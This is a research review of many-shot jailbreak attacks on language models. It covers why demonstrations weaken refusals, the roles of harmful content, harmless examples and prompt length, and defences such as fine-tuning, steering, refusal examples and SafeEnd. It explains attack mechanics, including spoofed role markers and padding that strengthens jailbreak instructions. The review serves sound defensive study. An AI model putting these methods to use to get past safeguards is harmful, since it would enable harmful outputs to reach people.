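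Researchers could test the two accounts directly by fine-tuning a language model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of the same demonstrations and comparing the results with prompting. If the retraining account is right, fine-tuning and prompting should move the activations in the same direction and change behaviour on unrelated requests in similar ways. The main experiments in the many-shot paper do not include this comparison. A mismatch would reduce the retraining account to little more than an analogy, though it would not prove that the model was inferring a task.

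The two accounts also differ over what examples can add. Inference selects among behaviours that the model can already produce, so p limits how harmful its answers can become, whereas fine-tuning can teach it something new. Most harmful answers probably draw on knowledge from pretraining, so ordinary jailbreak tests are a poor way to distinguish the accounts. Tasks with invented rules are better tests. Bigelow and colleagues tried one that swapped the meanings of the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personality traits, but their formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. Either account could explain this result, because the task could have had a very low prior or the model could have learned a new rule.

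Real models are sensitive to the order of the examples, which the simplest version of each account cannot explain. The Bayesian law gives the same answer in any order, and so does a gradient averaged over all the examples. Shen and colleagues showed LLaMA 7B the same eight news classification examples in ten different orders, and its predictions varied in a way that did not match fine-tuning. More complicated versions of both accounts could survive this result, because order does affect training on one example at a time, as well as a learner that discounts some of its evidence.

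Neither account predicts that a model will comply less after seeing more demonstrations of compliance. Yet in the many-shot paper's tests with 32 to 256 demonstrations, the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64, while the rate on Qwen2.5 7B kept rising. Kim and colleagues had seen similar declines. These may occur because smaller models generally perform worse on very long prompts, an effect that neither the Bayesian law nor the gradient formula includes.

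## What the model picks up: harm, helpfulness, format or length

Each demonstration in a many-shot attack has a harmful subject, an assistant that complies and a particular layout, and it makes the prompt longer. Researchers need to know which of these features changes the model's behaviour, regardless of whether the examples work through inference or through something like retraining.

If harmful content in the prompt is what weakens refusals, developers can defend against the attack by looking for that content. This would not help if length is responsible, because a prompt full of innocent text could then weaken refusals too. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) supports the harmful-content explanation, and Kim and colleagues argue for length.

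### Harmless and harmful examples in the same prompt

Dai and Patel mixed N_b demonstrations of an assistant helpfully answering harmless requests with N_h demonstrations of it helpfully answering harmful ones. They compared three hypotheses about what determines whether a model complies with a final harmful request.

| Hypothesis | Compliance depends on | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | N_b + N_h | The examples teach that the assistant always complies |
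| Harmful count | N_h only | The model answers harmless requests anyway, so seeing them answered adds nothing |
| Joint count | N_b and N_h separately | Harmless examples might make the model more cooperative in general, or might strengthen its usual safe behaviour |

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, with up to 128 demonstrations in the main tests. They took 1,404 harmful requests from three public collections and ran each with two randomly chosen sets of demonstrations. A classifier judged whether the model had refused. Anything other than a refusal counted as compliance, so a vague or useless answer counted the same as a detailed harmful one.

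The first test kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the harmful share from none to all. The total-count hypothesis predicts that compliance will stay the same. That prediction failed for all four models in chi-squared tests, which check whether rates differ between groups by more than chance would explain. For Llama, Gemma and OLMo, it failed at every total from 4 to 128 examples.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker. Its compliance stayed low whatever the mix of examples, so the test can't show much about which ones matter for this model. The differences were significant at only four of the six totals, and at none when the test was repeated with harmless examples rewritten from the harmful requests to keep a similar sentence structure and length.

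With the rewritten examples, the other three models still complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose, which strengthens the finding. The prompts had the same number of examples and were of similar length, so the content of the examples must matter, at least for prompts of this size.

To choose between the two remaining hypotheses, Dai and Patel held N_h at 8, 16 or 32, varied N_b, and fitted a logistic regression:

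ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1),

where P is the probability of compliance. If harmless examples have no effect, β₂ is zero. A positive β₂ means that they raise harmful compliance, and a negative one means that they lower it. The last column below shows what each β₂ implies for adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Change in odds of compliance |
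|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% |

If a model would otherwise comply half the time, halving the odds reduces that to a third of the time. The effect in Llama was large enough to cancel out the harmful examples in one condition. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. The order of the examples also affected compliance in every model except GPT-OSS-20B.

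Only OLMo behaved as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. This is the result to expect on the inference account, because an assistant that refuses harmful requests is about as likely to answer a harmless one as an assistant that complies with everything. The drop in Llama and Gemma needs further explanation. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. A simpler possibility is that a model combines its examples into something like an average, as in the toy model by Anil and colleagues. Harmless examples would then pull that average away from the harmful ones without teaching the model anything about safety.

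### OLMo before and after preference optimisation

The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished model, so Dai and Patel could repeat the regression after each stage of OLMo's later training.

After supervised fine-tuning, examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests made the model more likely to comply with harmful ones. β₂ was +0.092, so 31 such examples would raise the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%. After direct preference optimisation, this effect was no longer detectable (β₂ = −0.011). Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance overall but left β₂ almost unchanged.

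Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training data changed along with the method. Safety prompts made up about 5% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning and about 10% of those for preference optimisation. The preference data also included 5,000 prompts in which related but independent questions, with answers, came before the final request. Those conversations look much like a series of harmless demonstrations. Another 22,303 prompts came from UltraFeedback, which OLMo's supervised fine-tuning had not used and from which Dai and Patel took their harmless examples.

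Most of the preference pairs were not designed to contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. In many, a large model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. This makes it harder to attribute the change to comparisons that specifically taught refusal. One test would be to train the version with the spillover to imitate only the preferred responses. If the spillover still disappeared, the data would be the more likely cause.

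A model can also lose the spillover without becoming safer in general. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave direct harmful requests to the smaller OLMo 3 7B at each stage of training. Its rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, one of the collections Dai and Patel used, fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then raised the rate. If the 32B model follows the same pattern, preference optimisation made it less sensitive to harmless examples but slightly more likely to answer a direct harmful request.

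Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, can produce a similar spillover. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 21 runs that fine-tuned chat models on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions and answers. All 21 weakened refusal, and the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 percentage points. Data for narrower tasks mostly had little effect, so the model may be picking up general helpfulness from varied instructions. If examples in a prompt acted like fine-tuning, as the retraining account holds, harmless ones should have increased harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma, but they reduced it.

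### Copying a format without complying

Dai and Patel tested whether models pick up layout and compliance together. They began every demonstrated answer with the same short phrase, which was a neutral label in one version and an agreeable opening in another. They counted how often a model copied the phrase and, separately, how often it complied.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had clearly learned from the examples how to begin an answer. It still copied the label most of the time in the condition where harmless examples pushed its compliance below its starting level. A developer who took the copied format as a sign that the attack was working would have been wrong.

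Gemma, by contrast, used the agreeable opening in 52.1% of compliant answers but only 0.1% of refusals. Dai and Patel think that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model has learned from the prompt. Training may instead have given Gemma a stock refusal that always starts with the same words. OLMo copied the format in some refusals, though less often than Llama.

These results show that a model can learn one feature of the examples without the other, but they don't show that the two are completely independent. Adding the agreeable opening to the demonstrations changed how often models complied, and the direction of the change differed between models.

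### The case for length

Kim and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their best evidence that length matters comes from filling 128,000 tokens with 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short harmful examples. The attack success rates on Llama 3.1 70B were 88%, 85% and 80%, respectively. Using 16 times as many examples made little difference when the total length stayed the same.

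But long examples also contain more to learn from. Arora and colleagues found that longer examples tended to shift behaviour more in their small models. If each token adds evidence, 128 long examples and 2,048 short ones could have similar effects because they contain similar amounts of it. This comparison is therefore evidence against the number of examples being the cause, but it does not separate the effect of length from the effect of having more to learn from.

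The controls seem more decisive. Kim and colleagues also filled prompts with harmless questions and answers, essays, or meaningless placeholder text. In several Llama models, these prompts raised the attack's success rate at least as much as harmful examples did. The researchers concluded that the models were not specifically learning harmful patterns.

All of these controls, however, came with an instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The filler therefore changed how well an existing jailbreak worked, and the experiments do not show that meaningless text can cause a jailbreak alone. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the researchers reported results only for harmful examples:

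| Model | Success rate, no examples | About 64,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 4% | 78% |

Length clearly isn't enough by itself, since two of the Llama models never complied. Content also made a very large difference in the tests with the jailbreak instruction, although the study names length as the main factor. At the full 128,000 tokens, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B was 15% with essays but 100% with one set of harmful examples. On Qwen2.5 7B, it was 10% with meaningless questions and answers but 96% with another harmful set.

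The sudden rise at the end may also be a sign that the models were breaking down more generally. The open models could take prompts of at most about 128,000 tokens, and the Qwen models needed an adjustment to their position encoding to get that far. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a much larger context window, showed no comparable jump. The researchers had checked their judge, GPT-4o, on question-and-answer pairs from public datasets, not on replies from models near their context limits. The judge's instructions emphasised whether the model had agreed to the request, so it might have counted some confused replies as successes.

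### Whether the two studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the lengths tested. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens, so even their longest main prompts would have held no more than about 64,000 tokens. With the ordinary instruction, Kim and colleagues saw most of the increase beyond that point. Below it, Dai and Patel's results count against a general effect of length, because adding harmless examples lengthened the prompt but compliance fell in two models and barely changed in the other two.

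Length does not explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples made it more compliant. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the success rate stayed close to zero, even though the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as examples were added. That fall was in line with the power law that Ackerman and Panickssery found on the same model.

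The choice of requests probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o models all refused when asked directly. Dai and Patel did not filter theirs this way, and Llama complied with a third of them before seeing any examples. Examples that weaken refusal only slightly could get a model to comply with many borderline requests but not with those it firmly refuses. Running both sets of requests through the same prompts would test this.

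The two studies also found different effects from harmless examples on Llama 3.1 8B. Dai and Patel found that they reduced compliance, while Kim and colleagues found that they raised the success rate from 2% to as much as 22% before it fell back. The jailbreak instruction most likely explains the difference. After an instruction to drop all safety rules, even a harmless answer shows an assistant carrying on without objecting, whereas in an ordinary conversation it shows only an assistant answering a harmless request.

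Experiments with agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) suggest that length has no consistent effect on refusal. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, and Grok 4 Fast's score dropped to zero. Changes in refusal at such lengths may therefore be due more to a general loss of ability than to the models' safety training.

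### Separating length from content

Research on ordinary tasks shows how hard it is to change a prompt's length and nothing else. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the information in a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens in total, Llama 3.1 8B still recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. The researchers concluded that length alone hurts performance, because performance also fell when the filler was blank space and when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

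Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the use of masking as a control. One small Qwen model had to find a number in 32,000 tokens of text. Neutral text barely reduced its accuracy, but masking the same text reduced it by 46 percentage points, perhaps because masking leaves long gaps between positions that did not occur in its training. Statements that resembled the target cut accuracy to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, blank space did far more damage than neutral text of the same length. Even meaningless filler can have its own effects, so an experiment on refusals would need several kinds of filler.

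Researchers could adapt the design of *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which tested safety classifiers on two sets of inputs that grew from about 250 to 32,000 words. In one set, harmless text surrounded a single harmful passage, and in the other, copies of the harmful passage filled the input. The share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught fell by 51 percentage points in the first set and 18 in the second. Most of the drop therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, and a smaller part came from length. The repeated copies also gave the classifiers more evidence of harm, which may have hidden some of the effect of length.

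For many-shot attacks, the missing experiment would vary harmful examples, harmless examples and length separately. The regression would then have one more term:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1) + β₃ ln L,

where L is the length of the prompt in tokens. Dai and Patel could not have estimated β₃ reliably, because their prompts grew almost in step with the number of examples. Neutral filler would break that link by letting researchers lengthen a prompt without adding examples.

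The tests would need an ordinary instruction, requests that models firmly refuse as well as borderline ones, and models with context windows of different sizes. If compliance rose at the same number of tokens in every model, length would be the likely cause. If it rose only near each model's limit, and accuracy on harmless tasks fell at the same point, general breakdown would be more likely. Neutral filler text would also help explain the drop in compliance in Llama and Gemma. If it lowered compliance as much as harmless examples did, the harmful examples would be losing influence as their share of the prompt shrank. If only the harmless examples lowered compliance, the models would be learning something from the assistant's behavior in them.

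## Whether training can remove the effect of more examples

The obvious remedy is to train the model to refuse despite the examples, whichever feature of them weakens its refusals. Training would help most if it made the power law less steep, because if it only raised the intercept, an attacker could still succeed by supplying more examples.

Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept but barely changed the slope, even when they trained on the attack itself. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery trained a small open model on similar material, and the slope became much flatter. If the first result holds in general, each increase in context window size will undo some of the protection from training. If the second does, developers could fix much of the problem during ordinary safety training.

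### Anthropic's experiments

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual training would remove the effect. They measured the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary dialogues. Harmful answers became less likely as training continued, but the exponent did not fall, so each further demonstration still raised the probability of a harmful answer much as before.

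Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model favours its most likely wordings. This could make a particular harmful answer look rarer without making the model safer. To check for this, the researchers recomputed Claude 2.0's probabilities at six settings of temperature, a number that controls how evenly a model spreads probability over tokens. The best setting lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

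A higher intercept still gives some protection, especially if the exponent α is small. With an α of 0.1 and a K of zero, an attacker needs about 2.6 times as many demonstrations if C rises by 10%, and 1,024 times as many if C doubles. Anil and colleagues accepted that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they worried that an attacker could lower the intercept again by adding a second kind of jailbreak.

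The researchers then trained the model directly on many-shot attacks. In the supervised version, each training prompt contained 1 to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which made eight combinations. The target answer to the final question was always harmless. The model trained on about a billion tokens, and the researchers tested it with up to 30 demonstrations to see whether it could resist attacks longer than those in training.

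Training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few harmful demonstrations, but adding more still raised their likelihood about as steeply. Examples of good answers had made another good answer more likely before training, but after enough training they had no effect, whether they showed replies to ordinary questions or harmless replies to harmful ones. Anil and colleagues thought this was because the model had already learned what good answers look like. The harmful examples still worked, which makes it less likely that training had instead damaged the model's ability to learn from examples.

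For reinforcement learning, the team used an early version of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model. They replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to 10 demonstrations, and a reward model penalised harmful answers. Again the intercept rose, the slope stayed the same, and K, the floor of the curve, changed little. Varying the share of attacks among the training prompts, up to half, made no real difference. The researchers concluded that none of these methods gave lasting protection, but left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might.

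*Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a toy experiment. Researchers fine-tuned a small transformer to cap its numerical predictions at a threshold, then prompted it with examples that ignored the cap. The more of these examples the prompt contained, the more often the model's predictions exceeded the threshold. Fine-tuning therefore didn't remove the effect of contrary examples, at least in a model this simple.

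### Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples in a single pass. The attacks in this data contained 8 to 65 demonstrations. Some showed an assistant answering harmful requests, and others showed it insulting people who had asked harmless questions. Each attack ended with an appropriate reply, which was the only part the model was trained to produce. The rest of the data was ordinary conversation and a few number-sequence puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt, an ability the researchers wanted to preserve.

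The tests used attacks with up to 48 demonstrations from four collections. Two of the collections had also supplied training data, but the tests used different items from them. Each attack had one version with the model's standard role markers and one with made-up markers. An attacker would need the made-up markers if the company running the model stripped the standard ones from user input.

The slopes below give the change in the logarithm of the average per-token negative log-likelihood each time the number of demonstrations doubles. A negative slope means that more demonstrations make harmful answers more likely.

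| Collection | Before training, made-up markers | After training, made-up markers | After training, standard markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests A (source of training data) | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests B | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests C | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults (source of training data) | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

With standard markers, the original model's slopes on the harmful requests were steeper than those in the first column, and its slope on insults matched the one there.

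On three of the collections, the slope changed sign, so more demonstrations made harmful answers slightly less likely. The model seems to have learned to treat a series of harmful examples as a reason to refuse. On collection A, the slope shrank by about 40% but stayed negative, so more demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely. This is odd because the model had trained on attacks from the same source.

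A flatter line on this kind of plot doesn't always mean that examples have less influence. Suppose training makes every harmful answer less likely by the same factor, however many demonstrations come first. This adds a constant to the negative log-likelihood. If examples used to lower it from 1.0 to 0.8, and training adds 0.5, they now lower it from 1.5 to 1.3. The drop is still 0.2, but that is 13% instead of 20%, so the line looks flatter on logarithmic axes. An added constant can't explain Ackerman and Panickssery's result, because it can't turn a falling line into a rising one. It would also keep the gap between the original and trained models the same, but on collection A the gap was wider for the longest attacks than for the shortest.

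The model's replies improved too. For each collection, the researchers generated 100 replies to the longest attacks, which had 48 demonstrations (28 for collection C). When the attacks used standard markers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 56%, 71% and 79% of the original model's replies to collections A, B and C appropriate, compared with 98%, 99% and 96% after training. On insults, the share rose from 4% to 100%. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were all within three percentage points of these.

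In a further experiment, the researchers also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the attacks. They hoped this would help it distinguish the real assistant's text from text imitating it. The method greatly flattened the slopes, and the model still did well on the other tests, but the researchers abandoned it because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

### Side effects of the training

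Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, and the model still refused toxic requests at least as often as before. The model's handling of direct harmful requests hardly changed, because the original model already responded appropriately to more than 90% of them.

The trained model kept its scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and on the digit-labelling task. The number puzzles in the training data may have helped preserve the digit-labelling score, and training without them might lower it.

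The trained model did less well in long, harmless conversations. When the judges compared both models' replies side by side, they preferred the original model's. In the published examples, the original often gave a detailed list where the trained model gave a short paragraph. The judges also rated replies one at a time, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 93% of the original model's replies and 88% of the trained model's as appropriate. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 78% and 69%.

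The researchers treated the two versions as equally good on this test because the differences were not statistically significant. With so few replies, though, the data would also fit a real drop of 13 points by the first judge's ratings or 21 by the second's. Ackerman and Panickssery expected more varied harmless conversations in the training data to solve the style problem.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

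| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic models, including Claude Instant | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Amount of training | About a billion tokens in the supervised runs | About 4,000 examples, at most 33 million tokens |
| Demonstrations in training attacks | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Demonstrations in tests | Up to 30 in the supervised runs | Up to 48 |
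| Negative log-likelihood | Summed over the answer | Averaged per token |

The measure probably matters least. If all the answers have the same length, averaging divides every value by the same number, which moves the line down without changing its slope. The amount of training can't explain the different results either, because Anil and colleagues trained on at least 30 times as much text and got the weaker result.

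The length of the training attacks is a better explanation, but it is unlikely to be the whole one. Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as any in their training data, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery never tested beyond the range they had trained on. A model could easily learn to resist 10 demonstrations and still give way to 30. If that had happened, the curve should have been flat up to about 10 demonstrations and then started to fall, but Anil and colleagues describe one unchanged slope with no such bend.

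Other studies differ on whether to train on short or long examples. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) presents theory and experiments in favour of training on short attacks. In *LongSafety* (2024), however, training two small Llama and Qwen models on long safety examples generally worked better than training them on a short version of the same data. The long examples also improved safety on short inputs.

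*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety data than its larger ones. This gives some reason to doubt that the effect of more examples is harder to train away in larger models, though it might be, because larger models often learn faster from examples.

The models also differed in how much training they had already had. Anil and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a version of Claude Instant that had not yet been through that stage. Ackerman and Panickssery started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already completed Meta's safety training, probably including practice against many-shot attacks. Their training may therefore have completed a resistance that Meta's had partly built. On the same model, Arora and colleagues found that Meta's tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but examples could still bring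 the behaviour back. The stage of training can matter too. In OLMo, Dai and Patel saw the spillover from harmless examples disappear only after preference optimisation.

The content of the training data might explain more than any of these factors. In Anil and colleagues' supervised data, the right final answer never depended on the demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery's data included both puzzles in which the model had to follow the examples and attacks in which it had to avoid following them. Training on both could have taught the model which examples to follow. Neither team tested this by leaving the puzzles out.

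Fine-tuning can change how a model learns from examples. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained to predict the values of mathematical functions from example points. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reduced the error at every number of examples, bringing it closer to that of a standard statistical method. But the supervised models got worse at predicting the most jagged functions, which were unlike those they had trained on. A change that looks complete on material similar to the training data may therefore not carry over to other material.

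### Forecasts beyond 48 demonstrations

Ackerman and Panickssery also estimated when their trained model would start to fail on collection A. They judged that jailbreaks begin when the average negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1.0, which has a logarithm of 0. With made-up markers, the trained model's line starts at 0.10 for one demonstration and falls by 0.013 with each doubling. It therefore reaches 0 after

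0.10 / 0.013 ≈ 7.7 doublings,

or about 200 demonstrations. The researchers' own figure was roughly 2⁸, or 256, which would take about 32,000 tokens. By this estimate, training had only delayed the attack on collection A.

The forecast is very sensitive to the threshold, which looks too high. With made-up markers and 48 demonstrations, the original model's line had dropped to −0.06, yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate. If jailbreaks began at −0.06, the trained model would reach that point after about 12.3 doublings, or 5,000 demonstrations. The slope might also change in longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery thought this unlikely because Anil and colleagues had seen no such change with hundreds of demonstrations. If it did happen, they suggested training on longer attacks.

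Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and said the forecast lay well outside it. But Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists a 128,000-token window for the 8B model too, and Kim and colleagues ran that model at that length, so researchers could check the forecast on the same model. Ackerman and Panickssery's results cover one small model and only attacks that fit within 8,192 tokens.

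### Larger models and longer attacks

Meta has reported success against longer attacks on a much bigger model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour that follow demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, much as in the two studies above. Meta described this as "effectively neutralizing" attacks of up to 256 demonstrations, with little or no increase in over-refusal and little effect on most measures of helpfulness.

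The evidence for this is hard to assess. Meta used internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce, and the published results are for its largest model, with 405 billion parameters. The many-shot test also had no accompanying set of harmless requests, so Meta did not measure over-refusal under those conditions.

Ackerman and Panickssery's results for the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can serve as an outside check on Meta's method. Meta said it used the method in fine-tuning its models, so the 8B version had presumably received this training. Yet after 48 demonstrations, the model replied inappropriately to 44% of the requests in collection A and to nearly all the questions designed to draw insults. Meta's method may have worked less well on its smaller model, or the training data may have included few insults.

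Meta's 8B model did better in Kim and colleagues' tests, almost never complying with requests that it refused when asked directly, but the 70B model did comply when the prompt was near its maximum length. Meta's training may well protect a model against requests it already refuses firmly, up to some prompt length, without removing the effect of examples on borderline requests.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports that attacks on the newer models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 still succeeded more often when the prompt contained more harmful demonstrations.

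Activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, is an alternative to retraining. Ackerman and Panickssery tried it against many-shot attacks with several kinds of vector at various layers, but the change was either too weak to matter or also disrupted the model's normal use of its context. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports better results against four other jailbreaks in prompts lengthened with padding. Safety instructions in the prompt lost their effect as the padding grew, but changing the activations at every token kept working. A many-shot attack would be a harder test, because hundreds of harmful examples push a model towards compliance in a way that harmless padding doesn't.

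## Whether filters and added safety text work without spoiling ordinary use

A developer can also change the model's input or output without changing the model itself. Adding safety text to the prompt requires few resources, and developers can do it even with only API access. A filter requires more, but because it is a separate program, examples that weaken the model's refusals don't necessarily weaken the filter.

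Filters and added safety text apply to every conversation, and nearly all conversations are harmless. A defence that stops most attacks could still do more harm than good if it made the model refuse many ordinary requests or answer them badly.

### Refusal examples and warnings

In-context defence puts one or two examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before the user's message. Wei and colleagues proposed it alongside their few-shot attack. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model.

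| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

The refusals almost stopped an attack with one demonstration but were less effective against attacks with more. With two refusals, 10 demonstrations worked about as well as 6 did with no defence, and 5 worked about as well as 4 did. These equivalents come from straight-line interpolation in the "no defence" column.

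The researchers' mixture model predicts a trade-off of this kind. Suppose a refusal is as strong a sign of the safe source as a compliant answer is of the harmful one. After h compliant demonstrations and s refusals, the odds of the harmful source are

λ/(1 − λ) × e^(Δ(h − s)),

where λ is the starting weight on the harmful source and Δ is the strength of each example as evidence. Only the difference between h and s matters, so two refusals should do very little against hundreds of demonstrations.

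Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 demonstrations and requests from their deception category. Putting refusal examples before the attack cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Warning the model that someone might be trying to jailbreak it cut the rate to 2%. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern.

The warnings came both before and after the attack, while the refusals came only before it, so it isn't clear why the warnings did so much better. Wei and colleagues found the opposite ranking against the jailbreak that used automatically found character strings. On Vicuna, two refusals cut its success rate from 60% to 4%, while a safety reminder in the system message cut it only to 39%.

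Anil and colleagues left the effect of the warnings on ordinary use to later work. This gap is serious because adding a warning about manipulation to every message might well make a model treat harmless ones as manipulation. There is better evidence for refusal examples, at least on general tests. With two of them in the prompt, GPT-4's score on the conversation test MT-Bench rose from 8.89 to 9.24 and Vicuna's fell from 6.68 to 6.59, while replies took at most 2% longer. But MT-Bench isn't designed to include harmless questions that look harmful, so these scores are weak evidence about over-refusal.

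Wei and colleagues also ran the automated search with the refusals already in place, to test attackers who knew about the defence. Two refusals lowered the average attack success rate on three open models from 65% to 40%, a much smaller reduction than against attacks prepared without the defence in mind.

### One refusal example after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes a variant called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's request instead of before it. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reported average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 2.8% (the results in the paper's table average 2.3%). The average covers four attacks, two based on demonstrations and two that work over several turns, each tried on two collections of harmful requests.

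The next table gives their HarmBench results for the standard many-shot attack alone. The utility score is the average of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, conversation and long documents.

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success rate | Utility score | Extra time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 33.9 | – |
| Ten refusal examples | 55.0% | 33.2 | 0.3 s |
| Filter for improbable wording | 56.5% | 33.5 | 0.9 s |
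| Generating and ranking five replies | 52.0% | 32.8 | 7.5 s |
| Fine-tuning, first method | 28.0% | 31.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning, second method | 25.0% | 32.1 | – |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 33.6 | 0.05 s |

SafeEnd improved safety more than both fine-tuning methods and reduced utility less. It also barely changed over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama refused 9.0% without the defence and 9.2% with it, compared with 28.0% after the second kind of fine-tuning. On a second set, Qwen2.5 7B's refusals rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

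The benefit was smaller on commercial models, which already resisted the many-shot attack fairly well. The attack's success rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of SafeEnd's effect comes from where the example is placed. The many-shot attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time when the researchers put the same example at the start of the prompt, and 42.5% when they put it in the middle. The 58.0% figure is close to what Anil and colleagues found for refusals placed before an attack. These results also suggest that the ten refusal examples in the table might have worked much better at the end, a placement Wei and colleagues had already mentioned as a possibility.

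These results fit poorly with the researchers' explanation that the refusal acts like a strong fine-tuning update, pulling the model's representation of the user's request back towards the region it associates with harm. If the effect depended on the strength of the update, the example should also have worked at the start. These models also process text from left to right, so text after a request cannot change how the model has already represented it. An example placed after the request can only affect what the model computes afterwards, including the start of its reply.

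With SafeEnd, the last request in the prompt is no longer the user's, so it is unclear which request the model is answering. The model might return to the user's request and refuse it, or it might continue from the added example. Both would count as successful defences. On harmless tests, models usually seem to return to the user's question, because their scores would otherwise have collapsed. For harmful requests, the only reported result is how often the attack succeeded, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

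With SafeEnd, both multi-turn attacks had a success rate of 0.0% on all four models and both collections. One of these attacks had succeeded every time on GPT-4o without it. SafeEnd may be a very good defence, or the models may have lost track of conversations that spread the harmful aim over many messages. To find out, judges could read the replies and record which request each one addressed. Researchers could also put the example just before the user's final message, which would keep it late in the prompt but leave the user's request last.

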